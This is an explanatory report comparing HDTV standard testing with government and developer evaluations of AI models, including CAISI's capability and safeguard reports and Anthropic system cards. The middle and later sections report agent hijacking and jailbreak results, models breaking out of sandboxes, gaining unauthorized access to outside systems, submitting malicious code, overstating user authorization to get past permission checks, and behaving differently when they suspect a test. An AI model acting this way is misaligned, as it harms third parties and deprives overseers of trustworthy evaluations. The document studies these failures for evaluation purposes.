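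The laboratories had transmitted a picture in one high-definition format and converted it for a screen built for the other. Viewers marked it down by only 0.04 grade when an interlaced picture appeared on a progressive screen, and by 0.18 grade when a progressive picture appeared on an interlaced screen. Both were far below the 0.7 grade that the committee had allowed for, which suggested that viewers would notice little loss of quality from mixed formats. But the computer companies were mostly worried about cost and compatibility, which a viewing test could not measure.

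On November 25, 1996, broadcasters, computer companies and receiver manufacturers agreed that the FCC should adopt all of the standard except the video formats. The Federal Register text shows that film makers took part in the talks but did not join the agreement. The FCC adopted the standard on those terms on December 24. FCC chairman Reed Hundt told the Los Angeles Times, in *FCC Approves New Industry Standards for Digital TV*, that the decision ended a policy that had made the television "the dumbest appliance in the house".

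The market did not settle on one format either. CBS and NBC broadcast in 1,080 interlaced lines, while ABC and Fox used 720 progressive lines, and television sets converted both formats to fit their screens.

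## How do governments compare AI systems now?

The closest current equivalent to the television tests is a series of reports by a center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. The center runs Chinese and American AI models on the same tasks and publishes the scores. It started as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its reports rank models by capability and compare some of their safeguards, but no government body is known to have run a comparison to choose the safest system.

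### Five reports on Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI did not invite developers to enter their models. Most of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so CAISI could test those without their makers' help.

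| Published | Model and developer | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Behind the best US models on almost every benchmark, and much easier to misuse |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Best Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1 |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | About eight months behind the leading US models |
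| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Level with a US model released six months earlier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Preliminary, hacking skills only: ahead of GLM-5.2, well behind the best US models |

In the first and broadest report, CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The gap between the US and DeepSeek models was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

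The security results were more lopsided. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent (a model working with tools on a user's behalf) will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow such instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details in a simulated environment. CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which is wording a request to get past a model's usual refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US reference models.

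CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking shows how much the gap between two models depends on the test. GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, and Kimi solved 40.0 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8 percent and Kimi 89.3 percent. Kimi scored slightly higher on one set of mathematics problems, with 93.1 percent to GPT-5's 91.8 percent.

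CAISI also measured how often models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese and 7 percent in English. CAISI warned readers not to compare these scores with those in its first report because it had since enlarged its set of questions. The Advisory Committee had faced the same problem when it compared its 1995 results with earlier ones.

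### One scale for models and tasks

A studio reference picture linked television tests done years apart. CAISI makes a similar link with item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. When students answer different but overlapping sets of questions, the method can jointly estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions, so it can compare models that did not all attempt the same tasks.

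CAISI (2026) set out the method in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's odds of success are p/(1 − p) = e^(θ − δ), where p is its probability of success. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. CAISI then converts capability into points, with every 400 points multiplying the odds by ten, so one unit of θ is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points.

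Suppose a model has even odds (1 to 1) of succeeding at a task. A model 200 points higher has odds of 10^(200/400), or about 3.16 to 1, and succeeds about 76 percent of the time (3.16/4.16). A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and succeeds about 91 percent of the time (10/11).

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and about 61 percent of the time on a task that V4 solves once in ten attempts.

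CAISI got its figure of eight months by finding when an American model had first reached V4's level. The closest match was OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months before V4. The same calculation puts GLM-5.2, from June 2026, level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On hacking alone, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model, so if one task is harder than another for one model, it is harder for every model. Real models are better at some subjects than others, so the results depend on how much each subject counts. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The Special Panel set no such weights.

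No choice of weights could have put V4 ahead of GPT-5.5 in CAISI's ranking, because GPT-5.5 beat V4 on eight of the nine benchmarks and tied on the other. Opus 4.6 scored 999, about 200 points above V4, but V4 did slightly better on all three mathematics benchmarks and on one of the two science benchmarks. A buyer who cared mostly about mathematics could reasonably have preferred V4. GPT-5.5's lead over V4 resembles the digital systems' lead over Narrow-MUSE on spectrum, while comparing V4 with Opus 4.6 is more like comparing two of the digital systems.

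CAISI gives each score a 95 percent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the results. V4 scored 800 ± 28, and GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, scored 749 ± 46. If the two errors are independent, the 51-point gap has a margin of error of √(28² + 46²), or about 54 points, so the two models could be equally capable. The intervals also don't account for the choice of benchmarks, which could change the scores by more than chance does.

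### Private tests and the developers' own scores

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were some two months old. CAISI estimated the lag at eight months because it used benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's technical report, and V4 did worse on them. Two of these benchmarks were not public. PortBench, which CAISI wrote, tests whether a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language. The other was a restricted set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests.

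Held-out tests keep their questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. V4 was only 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of software engineering, but 34 points behind on PortBench, a held-out test. Training on public questions might explain some of that difference but not all of it, because V4 was also 39 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges drawn from a public website. The kind of task also seems to matter.

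CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result. Z.ai placed its model roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but it scored 41.7 percent on PortBench, compared with 60 percent for the older Opus 4.6.

A low score can also come from running a model badly. CAISI checked for this by repeating some of the developers' own tests with the settings they recommended. It reproduced DeepSeek's result for V4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics benchmark. For GLM-5.2 it also used a mathematics prompt that Z.ai supplied, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. These checks show that CAISI set up the models properly. They cannot show whether PortBench is a good test of software engineering,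 because outsiders cannot inspect its questions.

### What the reports measure about safety

CAISI combines its capability results into one score but publishes its security and safeguard results separately. The GLM-5.2 report suggests why a single safety score would be hard to defend.

CAISI first tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, and none ever worked on GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks for each model. It took more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones, so its rank depended on the attacker's effort.

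The misuse tests also gave mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a web browser's software step by step. A buyer's assessment of its safeguards against hacking will depend on which test the buyer thinks is closer to real misuse. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

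CAISI changed the test conditions according to what it was measuring. For capability, it tested versions of the American models with their outer layer of safeguards turned off, to see the most each model could do. For safeguards, it tested the American models as the public gets them, including any filters their makers add. It tested the Chinese models without added filters, because people who download them have none unless they install some. That is a fair comparison of products as people might use them, but not of the models alone. CAISI warned that tests through Z.ai's own online service might give different results. It also noted that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so a good score on tests that use only prompts gives limited assurance.

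The latest comparison in the series is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published on July 23, a week after Moonshot AI released the model. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and scores how far it gets in turning each one into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running an attacker's code on the target machine, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

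The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete break-in requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Most capable US models | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the break-in once in ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so six and seven times. The network had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-guarded company.

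The two bodies were right to call the assessment preliminary. Kimi K3's overall hacking score has a wide confidence interval because it is based only on ExploitBench. The assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench, but CAISI's report two weeks earlier had given it 21.4 percent. Neither report explains the difference, which is about a third of Kimi K3's lead.

If the worry is that criminals will use a model, a lower score on these tests means it is safer. The reports describe models with lower scores as lagging behind. That wording suits a race between countries, but it would mislead an agency that wanted to know which system could do the least damage.

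### Are the comparisons fair?

The choice of comparison model can decide the result. In 2025 CAISI reported that GPT-5-mini, an American model, did the same work as DeepSeek V3.1 for 35 percent less on average. The security news site iHLS points out that CAISI had matched the two by performance, not size. For DeepSeek V4 in 2026, CAISI discarded the American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text by which developers charge), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

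The rule makes sense for a buyer who wants an American substitute at a similar price. But the two reports used different American models, so they do not show whether Chinese models in general were getting cheaper relative to American ones.

CAISI could also have picked tests on which Chinese models did badly. It says it committed to its benchmarks for V4 in advance and chose none based on results. Readers cannot check this, nor can they check the contents of PortBench and the hijacking and safeguard tests. CAISI has promised fuller descriptions of PortBench and its scoring method. The television proponents had more opportunity to check the tests, because their engineers helped plan them and could dispute the data in open meetings. The GLM-5.2 report quotes Z.ai's claims about its own model but includes no response from Z.ai to the findings.

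The most obvious objection is that the US government is judging foreign competitors of American AI companies. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 results, he said "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. NIST describes CAISI as part of its effort to secure American leadership in AI. The FCC cared less about who built the equipment when its Advisory Committee eliminated the only Japanese system in 1993.

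CAISI's later findings are some evidence against simple bias. It reported that V4 was usually cheaper than its American counterpart and that GLM-5.2 was probably the hardest open-weight model to hijack. The British institute helped test Kimi K3, which makes those results harder to dismiss as American advocacy. Bias could still enter through the choice of what to measure. For example, an American model was unlikely to do worse than a Chinese one at resisting Chinese Communist Party narratives.

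The comparisons also include several American models, though the headlines are about China. In the GLM-5.2 report, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 percent of the hacking challenges and Opus 4.8 solved 48.4 percent. CAISI drew no conclusion about which American company's system was better or safer.

### Newer benchmarks and shared methods

The center has also begun to build tests with industry. DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with Scale AI, came out on October 28, 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to make a particular compound. Scale's experts wrote questions with ambiguous purposes because earlier benchmarks had focused on plainly harmful requests. Scale keeps the questions secret so developers cannot train on them.

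Scale tested about 30 models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. A more accurate model is a better chemistry assistant but could also give more help to someone making a weapon, so accuracy does not rank the models by safety.

The more useful finding for safety was that models usually answered a question even when they recognized that it might have a harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse questions with high risk and little benefit and to answer those with low risk and high benefit, but they showed no such pattern.

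The division of labor resembles that of the television tests. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale, a company that also builds tests for private customers, wrote the questions and ran the tests. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

NIST's testing division announced a separate program, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the program will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. NIST describes it as a "sequestered testbed environment" for researchers, so outsiders should be able to run their own models against hidden questions, which CAISI's private benchmarks do not allow.

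On November 24 the center published draft guidance for measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for public comment until February 22. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term now in the center's name.

The British institute's shared methods matter as much as its own results. CAISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, software that the British institute built and gives away, so the two countries can repeat each other's work. Both countries belong to an international network whose members include Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance on good evaluation practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its members were still discussing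 how to evaluate AI agents, which act over many steps and are harder to test than models that only answer questions.

### Testing out of public view

While these bodies were agreeing on methods, the White House made part of the American work secret. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory license for releasing a model.

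A week later, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about the reports and praised the center for publicly comparing Chinese and American models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI published reviews of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so any pause was either short or did not apply to Chinese models.

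The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework itself is not classified. The administration then previewed it to selected companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. More than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy favors the largest companies because everyone else has to prepare for rules they have not seen.

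Efforts to obtain the framework through the courts have produced little. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September the government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows pictures of the pages. The two sides then agreed on releasing documents, but the administration later declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October, the public still did not know which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

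Governments have a good reason to hide test questions, because developers could train on them, but less reason to hide the testing rules. The television committee published its test plan in advance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept the outputs of advanced AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and the same argument applies to a government's tests of AI.

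The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". If that is right, the framework comes closer than CAISI's reports to deciding which systems people can use. But the order describes a test of how dangerous a model's hacking skills are, which determines whether the government looks at the model early. The order does not provide for ranking rival systems by safety or preferring the safest.

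## Why is the safety of an AI system harder to measure than a television signal?

The television laboratories measured things that engineers could express in decibels or as viewers' ratings, and a prototype worked the same way whether or not anyone was testing it. Tests of AI safety have neither advantage. Television testing had milder versions of most of the difficulties described below.

### Safety has no agreed unit

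AI safety covers at least three kinds of failure. Misuse means a person gets a system to help with something harmful. Misbehavior means the system does something its user and developer did not want, such as working around a restriction to finish a task. Researchers call a tendency to misbehave misalignment. Unreliability means the system gets things wrong. A system that avoids one kind of failure may still be prone to the others.

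The test results for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026, are mixed. Developers report their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model compares it with earlier Claude models.

| What Anthropic measured | How Mythos 5.1 did |
|---|---|
| Responses to single harmful requests | Undesirable somewhat more often than with recent Claude models |
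| Resistance to instructions hidden in material the model reads | Best of any Claude model so far on an outside benchmark |
| Misaligned behavior overall, in an automated audit | Better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, slightly worse than Opus 5 |
| Cooperating with misuse and accepting unverifiable claims of authorization | Somewhat more readily than Opus 5 |
| Ignoring explicit constraints or falsely claiming to have finished a task | Less often than previous models |
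| Honesty when its instructions ask for a false statement | Worse than recent Claude models |

A company worried about malicious users might therefore prefer Opus 5, while one worried mainly about an agent ignoring its instructions might prefer Mythos 5.1. Further testing would not settle which company was right, because they want different things.

Psychologists have long faced the related problem of testing for things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that its score is good evidence of what it is supposed to measure. An AI benchmark turns an abstract quality into a task and a scoring rule. One well-known benchmark tests "multi-step mathematical reasoning" with grade-school word problems and requires an exact match with the right answer. Either the task or the scoring rule can fail to capture the quality. A math competition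 that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score on its problems may be poor evidence of how well the model handles awkward numbers.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports on 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, reviewed by 29 experts. About 78 percent of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Definitions in alignment benchmarks were often contested, and "harmlessness" is a typical example. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53 percent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately often. The review also stops at 2024, so it omits the newest tests.

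Television's planners faced a similar difficulty, since they had ten criteria and no weights for them. But they could judge picture quality against a reference. Everyone accepted that an ideal system would reproduce the studio picture exactly, so any visible difference was a fault. AI testers have no such reference for many requests. When someone asks how to make a chemical that has both industrial and harmful uses, experts may disagree about whether an ideal system would answer or refuse.

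Bean and colleagues recommend splitting a broad quality into parts and measuring each one separately. This approach is convincing for individual parts of safety, some of which are quite concrete. For example, a test can record whether an agent sends a phishing email after an attacker plants instructions to do so. But the approach leaves open how to combine the measures, a question the Special Panel also could not answer in 1993.

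### Rare failures need very large samples

Some failures matter even if they almost never happen. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, testers can ask how large p could be before a clean run became implausible, with a chance of only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0

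When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3 percent. After 1,000 it is 0.3 percent. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At a rate of one failure in 10,000, a service that handled ten million requests a day would still fail 1,000 times a day.

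While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic detected this in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it checked. A test of 5,000 trials would have a 61 percent chance of missing a failure that happens, on average, once in 10,000 trials.

The figure of 30,000 is also optimistic, because it holds only if the trials are independent and testers notice every failure. If testers ran 300 scenarios 100 times each, and whether the model failed depended entirely on the scenario, they would effectively have 300 trials and an upper bound of 1 percent. If testers catch only a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × d), so catching three-quarters of them raises the requirement from 30,000 trials to 40,000.

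Unsafe behavior is hard to detect when the records run to many thousands of pages. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The company found them by searching about 141,000 records of test runs, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and the set contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four cases and no others as severe.

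A failure rate means little without a description of the situations it covers. There were four cases in 481 million records, but most of those records gave the model little opportunity to break into anything. UK AISI saw a much higher rate in its own hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5, in which internet access was deliberately on and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. That is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent.

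Television engineers also dealt with rare errors, but they could collect huge samples in seconds. Their limit for transmission was three wrong bits per million. At 18.8 million bits a second, a 20-second measurement covered 376 million bits, so a receiver at the limit made more than 1,100 errors. Engineers could also raise the noise steadily and watch the errors increase, which let them predict how a receiver would perform at noise levels they had not tested. AI testers have no single variable they can raise in this way. The closest television came to this problem was a fault that depended on circumstances nobody had tested, such as the interference with NTSC sound that the laboratories missed until 1995.

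People who think testing works well enough have two good arguments. AI tests are much cheaper to repeat than television tests, so running 30,000 trials of a short task is realistic. Testers can also search for the situations most likely to cause a failure instead of sampling at random, and finding no failures in such a search is stronger evidence of safety than the rule of three implies. Both arguments are weaker for long tasks, where a single trial may take hours and the ways of failing are hard to list in advance.

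### Small differences are expensive to confirm

A contest has to show that one system is safer than another, which can be harder than showing that a system is safe enough. In November 2026 Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other files and systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, and Mythos 5 in 39 percent.

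Testers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, called the power of the test, and no more than a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference that does not exist, called its significance level. If the true failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of scenarios that each model needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The gap between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample size. The table shows the formula's results for Anthropic's three figures and for two invented rates in between.

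| Failure rates compared | Scenarios needed per model |
|---|---|
| 3.1% and 3.3% (Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | about 121,000 |
| 3.3% and 5% | about 2,150 |
| 3.3% and 10% | about 213 |
| 3.3% and 39% (Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5) | 17 |

With 1,000 scenarios per model, the margin of error on the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would be about 1.5 percentage points, more than seven times the difference. Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence that both newer models break out much less often than Mythos 5, but almost no evidence about which of the two is better.

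Bean and colleagues found that only 16 percent of the benchmark papers they reviewed used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. The rankings in the rest could be largely due to chance.

The television results were also close in places, but engineers could trust a difference of a decibel or two between systems because a receiver's threshold for noise varies little from one measurement to the next. They disagreed about how much such a difference mattered.

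A contest could reasonably treat a difference of 0.2 percentage points as a tie. Seventeen scenarios are enough to find a gap like the one between Mythos 5 and its successors, which is the kind a government most needs to know about. The ability to find such gaps is probably the strongest practical argument for comparative safety tests. The argument weakens as the leading systems improve, because their failure rates get closer to zero and to one another, and each further comparison requires more trials.

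### A model can notice that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness occurs when a model recognizes or suspects that it is being tested. Sometimes the model writes this suspicion in its answer or reasoning. In other cases researchers can find it only by examining the model's internal activity. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make the test result too favorable.

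cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains how Anthropic measured it for Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator, equipped with tools for reading the model's internal activity, reviewed each record of a behavioral audit. A second model then gave the record a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested had influenced something the model chose to do.

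| Model | Share of audit records scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

UK AISI reported a higher figure in December 2026, when it found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The two figures measure different things, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on it. The two organizations also used different scenarios.

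Neither figure gives the size of the effect on behavior, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for publishing little about it. A simple calculation shows why the size matters. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of the trials, misbehaves at rate a when it suspects one and at rate b when it does not. Testers observe the mixture:

observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96 percent of test cases and misbehaves in 1 percent of all cases. If suspicion makes no difference, the model would also misbehave in 1 percent of real situations. If suspicion prevents misbehavior completely, all the misbehavior came from the 4 percent of cases in which the model suspected nothing, and it would misbehave in a quarter of real situations. Nobody has shown that the second case describes any current model, but the test alone cannot exclude it.

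In October 2026, UK AISI replayed its own incident, in which Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. The model attacked just as often when the testers told it that the target was a real and unrelated person. This suggests that a mistaken belief that the target was fictional was probably not the main cause, although the model may not have believed the testers. Newer Claude models attacked less and more often said that they were being tested. They may be safer, they may recognize this kind of scenario, or both.

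Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that behaves differently in tests is dangerous in that situation, even if its ordinary conduct is good. Cheema uses the term evaluation invariance for the desirable property of behaving the same way whatever the model believes about being tested. Anthropic also asks for this in its published principles for Claude, which say that the model may mention that it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences may be real.

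Television mostly avoided this problem because the machines could not detect that they were being tested, although their proponents knew a test was coming and could prepare the machines for it. When sets in stores did worse than the 1995 prototype, engineers could find the reason in the circuits.

The best defense of testing is that a model's awareness of being tested can be measured. Testers can compare the model's behavior with and without the cues that reveal a test, and examine its internal workings. Developers can also monitor real use, where there is no test to recognize. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no deliberate underperformance, openly malicious actions or long-running deception. This evidence is useful, but Anthropic also rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection,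 which it takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### A capability test finds a minimum

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on the model's real ability, and how close it comes depends on the testers' effort.

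Anthropic sells one model under two names, which makes the effect of safeguards easy to see. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to organizations that apply and are approved. When the safeguards block a request to Fable 5.2, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for hacking and Opus 5 for biology, so anyone who tests Fable is partly testing those older models.

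*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, were the same model but scored 5.1 percentage points apart on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The safeguards against hacking had interfered with tasks that involved no hacking. In Anthropic's own attack tests, every attack that succeeded on the protected version did so against the older model that had taken over. A tester reporting one score for "the model" would have to say which arrangement of models and safeguards produced it.

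Safeguards also change between releases. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as strong and the drop reflects fewer mistaken blocks. Testers could not confirm this from the number of blocks alone, because weaker safeguards would also block fewer requests. They would need one set of requests that the safeguards ought to block and another that they ought to let through.

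The amount of access outside testers have also matters. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated an early version of Mythos 5.2 in September 2026. METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR based these conclusions on remote use of the model and some information from Anthropic. For a broader picture, it refers readers to a later assessment, for which it saw much more of Anthropic's internal information.

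Other tests are saturated, meaning that scores are too near the top to separate one model from another. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards on running an online influence campaign, and it scored in the range that the company associates with a more serious level of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and because the campaign targeted simulated people, who may be easier or harder to persuade than real ones.

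The testers in a research exercise for Mythos 5.2 relied on estimates by graders and participants. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so a smoother setup might have produced better work.

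Television results were also lower bounds, because the prototypes had defects and receivers later improved. Those improvements took new circuits and several years, while a better prompt or a new tool can raise an AI model's score within hours. Television tests also saturated. In 1995, viewers could not reliably tell most of the test sequences from the studio reference. That was the goal for a picture, but a saturated test of a dangerous skill leaves the upper limit of the model's ability unknown.

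Supporters of capability testing answer that criminals have limited time and money too. If expert testers work much harder than a plausible attacker would and still fail, the result is informative even though it is only a lower bound. Testers can check their setup by reproducing a developer's published scores, as the US center did with DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models. Comparisons between systems also remain valid despite some underestimation, provided that testers put equal effort into each. Equal effort is hard to achieve when one developer helps with the setup and another does not, or when a prompt written for one model suits another badly.

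### Results go out of date and questions leak

The television laboratories took about four months to test each system. Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026, and Mythos 5.2 followed ten weeks later, on November 9, so an AI contest run at the laboratories' pace would publish its results after the tested model had a successor. METR had a smaller version of this problem, because its observations on Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release, and concern an early version.

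The television entrants also wanted to change their systems after testing, but engineers could read and judge each proposed change. A retrained AI model may change in ways its developer did not plan, as the mixed results for Mythos 5.1 suggest, so approving a description of the change would give less assurance.

Test questions or answers can get into an AI model's training data, a problem called contamination. The model may then score well by remembering answers instead of solving the problems. Television tests had no real equivalent. An encoder did not learn from the pictures it compressed, so a laboratory could use the same sequences for every entrant.

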